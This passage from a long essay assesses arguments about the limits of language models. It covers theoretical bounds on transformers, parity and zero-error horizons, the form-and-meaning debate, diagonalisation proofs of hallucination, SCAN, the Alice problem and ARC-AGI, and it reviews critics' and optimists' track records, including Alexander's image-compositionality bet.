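Chiang and Cholak also showed that layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the values inside a network, can make the model as confident as one likes. So the limit on confidence depended on details of the architecture that the claim "transformers can't compute parity" doesn't mention. Still, training may not find weights that work even if they exist, and experimenters have had a lot of trouble training transformers to compute parity on long strings.

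William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a more general bound in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They assumed that the precision of the transformer's numbers grows no faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Under that assumption, a circuit of threshold gates with a fixed depth and a reasonable number of gates can compute anything the transformer computes in a single pass. A threshold gate is essentially Rosenblatt's neuron.

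This bound doesn't exclude parity. Let T_k be a gate that outputs 1 if the string contains at least k ones. Then

parity = T₁ − T₂ + T₃ − T₄ + …

For 11000, T₁ and T₂ are 1 and the rest are 0, so the parity is 1 − 1 = 0. With two inputs, this network is the A − B network that computes XOR.

The bound probably excludes tasks with long chains of dependent steps. Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a text describes a thousand successive rearrangements. Most experts believe that no threshold circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size can work out the final order for lists of rearrangements of every length. Nobody has proved this, so the limit on transformers is conditional too.

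All of this assumes a single pass through the network. If a model can write out its working, it can note the order of the cups after each rearrangement and start the next step from there. It can compute parity in the same way. Reading 11000 from the left, it writes the running parity as 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next symbol. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024) that a slightly generalised transformer can do both tasks if the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. If the number of steps may grow as any polynomial of that length, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

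A theorem about what a model can compute in a single pass applies only when the model has to answer in a single pass. The bound holds for Heron 2 when it must answer immediately, but not when it can write out its working first, even though the weights are the same.

### GPT-5.2 and the string 11000

*Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, January 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 gave the parity of 11000 as 1, but the string contains two 1s, so its parity is 0. This error looks like a confirmation of Hahn's theorem.

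Sato was measuring what the paper calls a zero-error horizon, the largest size of problem up to which a model makes no mistakes at all. If T_n is the set of all problems up to size n, and C is the set that the model gets right, then

horizon = max {n : T_n ⊆ C}.

For parity, size is the length of the string. GPT-5.2 was right about all 30 strings of up to four symbols and wrong about at least one of the 32 strings of five, so its horizon was 4. Its horizon for multiplication was 126, because it got every product right up to 126 × 126 but answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414.

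Sato doesn't state whether reasoning was on in the parity test, but it was probably off. OpenAI's guide for programmers, *Using GPT-5.2*, gives the default reasoning effort as "none", and the model accepts a temperature setting only at that level. Sato's definition requires greedy decoding, which testers normally get by setting the temperature to zero. Confirming this would require the exact settings used in the test.

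The paper does report failures with reasoning on, but for a different task. On the web, GPT-5.2-Thinking often judged an unbalanced string of brackets to be balanced. These failures are stronger evidence of a weakness than mistakes in answers given without reasoning. But "often" means that the model was sometimes right, and failures on brackets aren't evidence about parity.

Even if Sato had stated every setting, the mistake on 11000 would have little to do with Hahn's theorem, which is about what happens to a fixed network as strings get longer without limit. Only 62 strings have five symbols or fewer, and a network of any reasonable size could treat each as a separate case. The theorem doesn't predict a failure at length five, so this failure doesn't support it, and correct answers on all 62 strings wouldn't have refuted it. The mistake comes from some more ordinary weakness in GPT-5.2,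 perhaps in how its tokenizer splits the string or in how little training it had on such questions.

Sato's title also goes further than the test. "Can't" suggests that no prompt would help, but the horizon depends on both the model and the prompt. In the paper's own results for the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, whose weights anyone can download, the horizon for multiplication ranged from 26 to 43 across five wordings of the same request. Still, Sato mainly wants to warn people who might use a language model in a bank or a nuclear plant, and one wrong answer to a simple question is a good reason for that warning.

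The obvious next test is to ask the same version of GPT-5.2 to write the running parity after each symbol. OpenAI advises users who leave reasoning off to have the model outline its steps. If the model then answered correctly, that would refute the claim "GPT-5.2 can't compute the parity of 11000" but would not affect Hahn's theorem.

### Form and meaning

Some arguments for a limit have the ambition of a proof but rest on a philosophical premise. The best known is by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, in *Climbing towards NLU*, from 2020. They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

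1. Meaning connects linguistic form with something that isn't linguistic form.
2. A language model's training data consist only of form.
3. Such data don't contain enough information to learn the connection.
4. So a system that learns only from such data can't learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pose as one of the correspondents. The octopus handles small talk well, but then the other islander reports a bear attack and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus will fail, because it doesn't know what words like "bear" and "stick" refer to.

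The main dispute is over the third premise. People write in response to the world, so the patterns in text carry a lot of information about it. A million messages about trains, for example, will reflect the fact that a train can't arrive before it leaves. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill et al., 2021) studies a simplified version of the question, in which a learner can find out whether two expressions have the same value. It proves that this is enough to reproduce the relations of meaning in a language where every expression has the same value wherever it occurs. It may not be enough in languages where the value depends on context. The third premise is therefore true of some languages and false of others, at least in this model, and natural languages depend heavily on context.

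The octopus example also combines two handicaps. The octopus has never seen a bear, and apparently it has never read anything about fighting one, because the islanders never discussed it. Language models have read a great deal about bears. If a model gives sensible advice about using sticks against a bear, this counts against the prediction that a learner without meaning would fail, though Bender and Koller can still deny that the model understands its advice. Their conclusion about meaning doesn't imply a low score on any particular test, so it is hard to use it to support a claim like "language models can't plan".

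The second premise limits the argument to systems that learn from form alone. Bender and Koller acknowledge this and accept that a system might learn some meaning from data that include more than form. Many current models have trained on pictures as well as text, and on rewards from programs that run their code. How much of this counts as more than form is debatable, but the argument doesn't automatically apply to these models. Bowman complained that people cite their paper for broader claims than it makes.

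### Proofs that apply to every computer

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim to prove that hallucination is inevitable, which here means that every language model must give some wrong answers. Their first theorem uses diagonalisation, a technique that Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinities are larger than others. Suppose there are only three models and three yes-or-no questions:

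| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | Yes | **No** |
| "Correct" answer | No | No | Yes |

The bottom row reverses each answer on the diagonal, so Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2, and Model 3 about question 3. The same construction works for an endless list of models and questions. However good the models are, there is a set of "correct" answers on which each of them makes at least one mistake.

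Such a proof reveals nothing specific to language models, because every step still works if you replace the three models with pocket calculators, chess programs or hand-written logical systems. The proof requires only that a computer can list the systems and that each of them always gives an answer. Any program that always answers meets these conditions, since a list can contain just one item. Mohsin and colleagues point out that the result doesn't depend on the architecture, the training or the prompt. It therefore gives no reason to prefer some other kind of AI, since every rival has the same limit.

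The theorem is also weaker than it sounds. Its "correct" answers are chosen to contradict the models, so it doesn't show that models must make mistakes about a real subject, such as arithmetic or train times. It is compatible with Heron 3's getting every timetable puzzle right. A computer can also calculate the "correct" answers by running each model and giving the opposite reply, so there is a program that gets all of them right, though it can't be on the original list. At one point the proof refers to listing all computable language models. If that meant every program that always answers, the list would have to include this program, which would then have to give the opposite of its own answer. The proof therefore needs a more limited list, such as all possible weight settings of one architecture.

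A second theorem extends the result from one mistake per model to infinitely many. The printed proof contains a slip. For question k, it contradicts model k mod (k + 1), which is always model k, so it contradicts each model only once. The theorem is still true, and the proof works if the construction contradicts model 0, then models 0 and 1, then models 0, 1 and 2, and so on, because this order returns to every model infinitely often.

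The third theorem concerns a real problem, the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given computer program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs. Mohsin and colleagues show that a language model which always answers "stops" or "doesn't stop" must be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only a finite number, someone could store the right answers to those in a table, use the model for the rest, and so solve the halting problem. Again, this limit applies to every computer program. A model could also avoid false answers by answering "I don't know", but the theorem allows only the two replies.

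Other results in the paper concern memory. A system of limited size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, and a learner can't work out the answer to a random question it has never seen. These limits too apply to any system, including a person or a library.

So these theorems do establish a limit at the most general level, but only on answering every possible question correctly, which nobody expected of any machine. The paper's claims about long inputs are more relevant, because some of them concern features of transformers. According to the paper, models make poor use of long inputs partly because training rarely covers the most distant positions. That would be a fault of the method only if developers couldn't train more on long texts.

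### Changing the method on purpose

Proofs about realistic tasks are rare, so researchers also use experiments. If they train the networks themselves, they can find out whether a failure depends on the architecture, the data or the training procedure.

In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could combine familiar words in new ways. They created SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands that a network has to translate into actions, such as "jump twice", which becomes JUMP JUMP. A person who learns a new verb can immediately understand it combined with "twice" or "and walk". Philosophers call this ability systematicity, and Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had argued in 1988 that neural networks couldn't explain it.

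Lake and Baroni trained several types of recurrent network, an architecture that reads its input one word at a time. They varied the size and other settings, and tried the networks with and without attention. The results depended almost entirely on how the test commands differed from the training commands:

| Test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random sample of commands held back from training | Over 99% |
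| Commands that need longer sequences of actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| New combinations with "turn left", after training on it alone | About 90% |
| New combinations with "jump", after training on it alone | 1.2% |

The networks did much better with "turn left" than with "jump" because the action for "turn left" had also appeared in other training commands, such as "walk left". "Jump" was the real test of systematicity, and the networks failed it almost completely.

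Lake and Baroni tried many configurations, so this failure is much better evidence about a method than one model's failure would be. The evidence covers recurrent networks with ordinary training on these data. Their subtitle is suitably narrow, referring to "sequence-to-sequence recurrent networks" rather than neural networks in general.

Five years later, the same two researchers got a different result. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, from 2023, describes a training procedure called meta-learning for compositionality. The network trains on a long series of small tasks. Words have new meanings in each task, and the network has to interpret new combinations of them after seeing a few examples. Memorising what "jump" means doesn't help, because it will mean something else in the next task, so the network has to learn to infer a word's meaning from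 the examples and apply it.

With this procedure, a standard transformer made errors on about 1% or fewer of the SCAN commands with a new verb. In a separate test with invented words, it got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for human participants. The improvement came from the training procedure rather than the change from recurrent networks in 2018 to a transformer, because transformers with ordinary training still did badly on the new verb.

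The 2023 result refutes the claim that no standard neural network can pass this test, but it doesn't undermine the 2018 result, which was about ordinary training. Even with the new procedure, the error rate was still 100% on commands that needed longer sequences than any in training. Evidence from two training procedures could now support a narrower claim about a limit on length.

The network may have succeeded only because it had practised exactly this kind of generalisation. That matters for explaining how people learn, since nobody drills children on thousands of tiny invented languages, but it matters less for whether a neural network can acquire the skill.

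### Failures that persist

Nobody outside a few companies can train large models under controlled conditions. Other researchers have to watch what happens as developers release new ones. In a post about Apple's puzzle paper, *Beware General Claims about "Generalizable Reasoning Capabilities"*, from 2025, the AI researcher Lawrence Chan objected to the step from failures on puzzles to claims about reasoning in general. To justify a step like that, a critic should be able to show that:

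- the simple task has something to do with the harder tasks that the claim is about;
- scores stay flat as models get larger, on a measure that would register partial progress;
- models from different developers fail in the same way;
- people have made serious attempts to fix the failure, with better elicitation and with further training.

Each condition helps rule out a different explanation. If larger models score no better than smaller ones, small size probably isn't the cause. If several model families fail, one company's data are unlikely to be the cause. Failed attempts to fix the weakness are the strongest evidence, because developers are good at fixing what they try to fix, and a weakness that nobody has tried to fix may persist for years through neglect alone.

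Whether a trend looks flat can depend on the measure. Sato gives two measures of multiplication for seven sizes of Qwen2.5:

| Parameters | Zero-error horizon | Accuracy up to 99 × 99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0 | 55.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 20 | 75.9% |
| 3 billion | 15 | 79.3% |
| 7 billion | 22 | 93.2% |
| 14 billion | 26 | 97.1% |
| 32 billion | 33 | 98.6% |
| 72 billion | 42 | 98.6% |

From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy rises by 17 points but the horizon hardly changes, so a critic looking only at the horizon could report that scale doesn't help. The two largest models have the same accuracy, but the larger one has a longer horizon. Part of that difference may come from the wording of the prompt, since across five wordings their horizons averaged 35.6 and 42.0, with overlapping ranges. Over the whole table, both measures clearly improve. The claim "language models make mistakes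 in multiplication" remains true at every size, but the mistakes become rarer and move to larger numbers.

The "Alice in Wonderland" problem is a good case for these conditions because it is simple. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, used a two-sentence puzzle that gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters, then asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has M sisters, the answer is M + 1, because Alice is also his sister. The researchers made four versions with different small numbers and gave each version to each model at least 30 times, using several types of prompt.

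Most models from 2023 and 2024 did very badly. The best averages were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4, and many other models never answered correctly. Accuracy also varied greatly between versions of the problem. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, though only the numbers had changed. With 30 attempts and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so chance can't explain a swing of that size. Changing the type of prompt didn't remove the swing.

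Nezhurina and colleagues also ruled out some simpler explanations for the failures. They kept the problem's first sentence and changed the question, asking how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. Models that failed the original problem did well on these. They could read the numbers, add, and count Alice as a girl, but often failed to combine these steps to answer the original question.

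Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released after the problem became public, solved nearly every version of it but did badly on a close variant that nobody had published before the model's release. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected that the original problem had leaked into its training data. To test whether a leak could have this effect, they fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original. Its score rose from around zero to nearly perfect on most versions, but it still failed the variant. Training on a problem can therefore remove a failure from a test without removing the weakness behind it. But this was one small model and one narrow kind of training, so the result doesn't show that the weakness can't be fixed.

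The training that produces reasoning models, which mostly uses unrelated problems, was a broader and more successful repair. On three newer variants, the largest conventional models averaged under 20%. Most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, while OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%. Many reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, still did much better on some numbers than on others. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% on a variant about Alice's friends. The paper is inconsistent about o3-mini, listing it among the models with strong swings in one place but describing its swings as weak in another.

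The averages rose a lot between the models of 2023 and those of early 2025, helped by a new kind of training within the same broad paradigm. The uneven results on trivial changes lasted longer than the low averages and appeared in models from several developers, so they are better evidence of a shared weakness. The swings were smaller in o1-preview, but its training data may have included similar problems.

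The paper appeared in January 2026, but the leading models in its main results are from early 2025 or before. Its statement that "current" models have this deficit was therefore already about a year behind the frontier at publication, and its results can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still fail. A proper update would need unpublished variants, since recent models may have trained on the old ones. It would also need many attempts at each set of numbers, since a model could average 90% and still get one version wrong nearly every time.

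## How the two errors distort the debate over deep learning

Reasoning models did better on the Alice problem than conventional language models. This counts against the claim "language models can't reason" only if a reasoning model is still a language model. People who argue about the future of deep learning often use different definitions without noticing, so both sides can treat the same success as evidence for their view.

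### What still counts as a language model

Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, defines large language models (LLMs) broadly, as any transformers that learned from a large body of text and that people use through ordinary language. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, qualifies even when it does mathematics, because it still writes its answer one token at a time. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, used the term more narrowly. When o3 did well on his first benchmark, he wrote that it "fixes the fundamental limitation of the LLM paradigm". Fodor therefore treats o3's results as evidence of what LLMs can do, while Chollet saw in them what earlier LLMs had lacked.

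Several kinds of system raise the same difficulty:

| System | Reason to call it a language model | Reason not to |
|---|---|---|
| A model that reinforcement learning has taught to write long working | It is still a transformer that picks one token after another | Its training rewards correct answers as well as likely text |
| A model that runs code | The model writes the program | An interpreter does the calculation |
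| A model inside a search program | Every candidate answer comes from the model | Another program chooses among the candidates |
| A model that has learned from text and video | The architecture may be much the same | It has learned from more than language |

No experiment can show which column is right, since this is a choice about words. But the choice has to stay the same from the prediction to the result. Suppose a critic says that language models can't solve timetable puzzles, and Heron 3 then solves them by writing and running a route-finding program. If she said beforehand that running code wouldn't count, her claim still stands. If she rules out code only afterwards, she has replaced her claim with a narrower one, which may be true but doesn't show that she was right all along.

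People sometimes redraw a boundary in good faith. Few critics in 2021 could have said which side of it a reasoning model would fall on, because they had never seen one. One good sign is that the new boundary leads to a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. Optimists redraw boundaries too. Someone who predicted that bigger models alone would solve a problem, and then cites a model with a new kind of training, has changed the claim from "bigger" to "bigger or different".

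The best-known critics also want different things. Yann LeCun wants neural networks that learn from video, Chollet has favoured program search guided by deep learning, and Gary Marcus wants to combine neural networks with symbolic methods. None of them thinks deep learning is useless, so a headline that cites them as saying "deep learning has failed" misrepresents all three.

### Chollet and the ARC puzzles

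Chollet published the test now called ARC-AGI-1 in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. Since each puzzle has its own rule, memorising old puzzles should be of limited use.

Chollet thought this would be hard for language models. On his account, training fills a model with millions of small programs, and a prompt fetches one and runs it. A model can also blend its stored programs, but he says in *Francois Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning* that this yields only "local generalization, not any real ability to make sense of new situations". This is a claim about how language models work in general, so it belongs on the rung "no model the method could feasibly produce succeeds".

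Chollet was more careful about the ARC test itself. According to *On the Dwarkesh Chollet podcast and the cruxes of scaling*, he told Dwarkesh Patel that only experience would show whether LLMs could master it. He doubted that LLMs alone, or scaling, would be enough, and thought that such methods had reached a plateau. *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises a talk from August 2024 in which he argued that LLMs had improved in their weak areas mainly through superficial and brittle fixes.

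For four years, ARC-AGI scores were consistent with Chollet's view. GPT-3 got 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o got 5% in 2024. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that o3 scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and said that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

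If o3 is a language model, it refutes his broad claim, at least for this kind of new situation. Chollet replied that o3 appeared to search through possible chains of reasoning, using a language model to guide the search and presumably another model to evaluate the chains. He had already described program search guided by deep learning as the best path to general AI, so part of his distinction between language models and systems like o3 predates o3. He also said that o3 differed from his proposal because its "programs" were instructions in ordinary language, which a computer can't run and check, and because it relied on examples of reasoning that people had labelled.

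However, Chollet acknowledged that he was guessing about how o3 worked. The token counts provide a little evidence. On 100 semi-private puzzles, o3 used 33.5 million tokens with six samples per puzzle and 5.7 billion with 1,024. Both runs used about 56,000 tokens per sample, so the larger one probably repeated much the same process about 170 times as often. With six samples, o3 scored 75.7%, so most of its improvement over GPT-4o didn't depend on drawing a thousand samples. The improvement must have come mainly from o3's training or from what it did within each sample, and the counts don't show whether "search" is a good name for the process within each sample.

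The result has other complications:

- OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training.
- The larger run cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, compared with $26 for the smaller run and about $5 for a person. A denial limited to affordable set-ups might survive the 87.5%, but it would have more trouble with the 75.7%.
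- Programs that simply tried many possible rules had scored up to 50% years earlier, so a fairly good score never required much flexibility.

Chollet's narrower claim is that simply scaling up the GPT models of 2019 to 2023 would not have produced o3's results. Those results do not refute this claim, and the tiny gains from GPT-3 to GPT-4o support it, although they can't show what a far larger model of the same kind would do.

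Chollet's interpretation came with a risky prediction that a harder set of similar puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, might reduce o3's score to under 30%, while a smart person would get over 95%. By 2026 the best scores on ARC-AGI-2 were above 90%, but they came from later systems, so they don't refute a prediction about o3. They do show that a system built around a language model can solve grid puzzles this hard. They show that a language model alone can solve them only if the systems that earned those scores were language models alone.

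He also said in advance that he would consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. He could therefore move on to the games of ARC-AGI-3 without changing his standard. His 2026 rule for those games allows general settings but not harnesses built for the benchmark. This is a fairly generous boundary, because it lets a language model have some help with its memory.

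### A bet about five pictures

In June 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander noticed that OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right things in the wrong combination. If he asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the lipstick might end up on the astronaut. Researchers use the term "compositionality" for the ability to combine parts correctly. Alexander guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most of these mistakes.

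A commenter called Vitor thought the trouble went much deeper, because systems like DALL-E lacked an internal model of the world. He wrote, "Truly solving this issue seems AI-complete to me," meaning that solving it would require solving the whole problem of artificial intelligence. His claim is therefore on the rung for models that the method could feasibly produce, and it gained a time limit when the two men agreed to a bet.

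The bet used five prompts. Besides the fox, they described a raven with a key in its mouth, a cat in a top hat, a llama with a bell on its tail, and a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball. Alexander would win $100 if, by June 2025, a model could draw at least three of the five scenes correctly in every detail, with ten attempts at each.

| Images from | Best model | Scenes correct | Judge |
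|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Google's Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same Imagen pictures | 1 | Raters at Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Edwin Chen of Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Google's Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, with the agreed judge's approval |

Alexander declared victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Imagen would not generate people, so he had replaced them with robots, and he gave the robot farmer the benefit of the doubt because it had a little hat. Readers objected, and raters at Surge AI, a company that evaluates AI output, accepted only the picture of the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, the basketball was more orange than red, and the farmer's surroundings didn't look much like a cathedral. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

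Forecasters were too optimistic as well. The community forecast in Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was a 90% chance that a model would win the bet during 2023, but none did. People also disagreed about later pictures. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, a user who tried Imagen 3 gave it four out of five.

Alexander's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that GPT-4o drew all five scenes correctly on the first attempt. The bet required much less. With ten attempts at a scene, a model that gets it right 6.7% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.933¹⁰ ≈ 0.5). A model needs a success rate of about 55% per scene to have even a 5% chance of getting all five right on the first attempt. GPT-4o could therefore draw these scenes fairly reliably, while Imagen's best pictures may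 have depended heavily on luck.

GPT-4o's success refutes the claim that no image generator of this broad kind could draw such scenes by 2025. It also shows that drawing these five scenes isn't AI-complete, unless GPT-4o is a general AI. But Vitor wrote "truly solving", and Alexander said he had bet on AI "mastering" compositionality. Five scenes are too few to establish either. GPT-4o's success also doesn't show that DALL-E 2 could draw the scenes, because the two models have different weights.

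In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agrees that Alexander won the bet but denies that GPT-4o had mastered compositionality. He asked it for five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, and it failed four times in a row. He also noted that the original prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, however, because Marcus reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee. He also thought GPT-4o was markedly better than DALL-E 2.

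Alexander himself found that GPT-4o got some details wrong when he asked for a picture of a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth. He suspects that the model has something like a limited working memory and that planning a picture in stages would help, but he admits that he can't prove this.

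### LeCun's moved table

LeCun helped found deep learning, and his objection is to learning from text. In *Yann LeCun*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview from before ChatGPT, he gave the example of someone putting an object on a table and pushing the table. A person knows that the object will move too, but LeCun believed that no text anywhere explains this. He said that a model trained on text, however powerful, even a "GPT 5000", is "never gonna learn about this".

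This claim belongs on the top rung of the ladder, "none could at any scale", for models that learn only from text. The argument has two premises:

1. No text says that the object moves with the table.
2. A model trained only on text can't learn a physical fact that no text states.

The first premise was doubtful, since many stories have someone wheel a trolley of luggage across a station or carry a tray of drinks. The second premise ignores the possibility that a model could infer a fact from many sentences that don't state it. A model could learn from such stories that things usually move with whatever they are resting on.

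Current chatbots normally answer LeCun's question correctly, saying that the object moves with the table. This shows only that today's systems can state the fact, which is weaker evidence against his claim than it seems. The interview transcript is on the web, so at least one text now explains the example, and many current models have also learned from pictures. A better test would give a model trained only on text new variations of the question, such as one in which the object hangs from the ceiling on a string and barely touches the table. Success on a good range of these would refute the original claim.

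Even a clear refutation would leave much of LeCun's position intact. In the same interview, he argued that text contains a tiny part of what people know about the world, and that a teenager can learn to drive in about twenty hours because of everything they have already seen. A model may have learned about objects on tables and still lack most of this knowledge.

His later claims vary in strength. PYMNTS's *Meta AI Head* quotes him saying that LLMs "cannot reason in any reasonable definition of the term", a claim about existing models. In a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". The word "just" leaves room for a language model as one part of a larger system.

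In 2026 he dropped that qualification, at least in some of his remarks. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in July that LLMs are useful and handle sequences of symbols well but won't lead to real intelligence. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026, in French) reports that he told an audience in Paris on 16 September that they are "not a viable path" to systems with human-like intelligence. His own proposal, JEPA, learns to build an internal representation of its surroundings and to predict how they will change. He has reportedly raised $1 billion for a company that works on such "world models", so he has a financial interest in the question, as do the companies that sell language models.

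The September claim is about human-like intelligence, so neither correct answers about tables nor a high score on one benchmark can refute it. The claim would be easier to test if LeCun said now which systems he would count as LLMs. If a future system predicts both text and video and is as capable as a person, he could call it a world model while his opponents call it a language model.

### The argument that the same weaknesses return

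The three cases are part of a longer argument in which each side generalises from the past. The sceptics' reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Each generation of models makes the same kinds of mistake.
2. Developers fix particular examples, but the kinds of mistake remain.
3. The best explanation is a flaw in the method.
4. Later models built by the same method will therefore make these mistakes too.

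In *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (2022), Marcus defended the second premise. He accepted that newer models had got some of his examples right, but said that "the general problems have not" been solved. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, he blames the mistakes on the lack of a model of how things unfold over time, and says that GPT-2's successors lacked one as much as GPT-2 did.

The premise is hard to test because the tasks change. In 2022, DALL-E 2 failed to put a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid beside it. In 2025, GPT-4o failed to draw five characters, several with the wrong number of limbs, heads or wheels. Both are failures of compositionality, but the second request is much harder. If critics increase the difficulty whenever models improve, they will always find the same kind of mistake. They have good reason to change the examples, since models may have trained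 on the old ones, but they can choose new ones of the same difficulty.

The number of attempts matters too. Marcus says he found half a dozen clear failures in GPT-4o in less than an hour. A critic would need about 20 prompts to find six failures in a model that fails 30% of them, and about 200 in a model that fails 3%. If the critic publishes only the six failures, the two models look equally bad.

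Some of the evidence is also out of date. Fodor argues that LLMs don't understand language as people do, and cites studies of ChatGPT and BERT, among other evidence. He counts o3 as an LLM, so his conclusion covers it too, but BERT's reliance on shortcuts is very weak evidence about o3. His stronger evidence includes a science test on which GPT-4's accuracy in physics fell from 65% on published questions to 26% on newly generated ones. That drop is good evidence that the score on published questions exaggerated GPT-4's ability, but it is still evidence about one model.

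The third premise needs the most support, because a weakness can also recur in successive models when they share data and post-training, or when nobody has tried hard to fix it.

### The argument that every denial falls

Optimists reason from a different list:

1. Critics said that AI couldn't do various things.
2. Later models did them.
3. Today's denials are no better than the earlier ones.
4. Today's denials will therefore fall too.

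Alexander makes this argument in both *My Bet* and his post about winning. He says that whenever people have claimed that some task needs "real understanding", AI has gone on to do it with better pattern-matching. His explanation is that understanding is just matching deeper patterns. In *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he asks why models that solve more problems with each generation should stop before they solve them all.

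The first weakness is selective memory. A claim that language models will *never* do something can fail on any day, but no amount of waiting can confirm it. So a list of "never" claims that experience has settled will contain only false ones, however many true ones people have made. To see how much this matters, suppose someone begins with no idea how often denials fall. If s out of n have fallen, a simple rule of thumb puts the chance for the next one at

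(s + 1) / (n + 2).

If all ten denials a person counts have been refuted, the chance is 11/12, or 92%. If the person also remembers to count ten denials of the same age that have not been refuted, it is 11/22, or 50%. Some of those ten may be refuted later, so a fair count needs a time limit, such as five years from the date of each claim.

Optimists have made failed forecasts too. Alexander's early claim of victory was wrong, and so was the 90% forecast for 2023. Vitor also reminded Alexander that in 2020 he had expected models with 100 trillion parameters by about 2022. A forecast can be right about the direction but too early, and that error may matter a great deal to an investor or a government.

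The second premise also mixes different kinds of success. GPT-4o is a successor to DALL-E 2 in the broad sense, and its pictures refute a claim about what image generators could become, which is enough for the optimists' argument. The mistake comes when someone cites the bet in reply to a report that a model on sale today fails at some task, and adds that the tester should have written a better prompt. The bet is no evidence that a better prompt would have worked, because nobody got DALL-E 2 to draw the five scenes.

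Successes that came with a new method are also harder to interpret. Surge AI describes Alexander's position as a form of the scaling hypothesis, the view that bigger but not fundamentally different models will fix most of today's errors. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 fits this view well. The ARC result doesn't, if Chollet is right that more computing power for GPT-4 would not have produced it. The bet falls somewhere in between. Imagen was a newer model, but it also processed its prompts with a language model trained only on text, whereas DALL-E 2 relied on a system trained to match captions to pictures. Alexander had predicted that a better language model would help, so he can fairly claim some credit, but the bet didn't test the effect of size alone.

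A corrected version of the argument is still fairly strong. Many confident claims that deep learning cannot do something have proved wrong within a few years, so a new claim that rests only on today's failures deserves little weight. That record is not a good reason to dismiss a claim that rests on a proof or on controlled experiments, because such claims are unlike most of those that proved wrong.

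### Marcus's record

Optimists mention Marcus more than any other critic, and his record is more mixed than either side usually admits. He has done worst when he treated particular failures as signs that scaling had reached its limit. According to Alexander, he responded to GPT-2's mistakes by suggesting it was time to consider investing in different approaches. GPT-3, which was mainly a larger model, soon answered the same questions well.

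Marcus's general warnings have held up better. He says he has argued since 1998 that neural networks generalise well within the range of their training data but tend to break down outside it. Lake and Baroni's experiments partly support him, since their improved network learned to use new verbs but still failed on longer commands. In *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, Marcus says that by AI "hitting a wall" he has mainly meant its difficulty with compositionality. Image generators have since become much better at compositionality but are still not fully reliable, so the difficulty was real, though "wall" was too strong a word for it.

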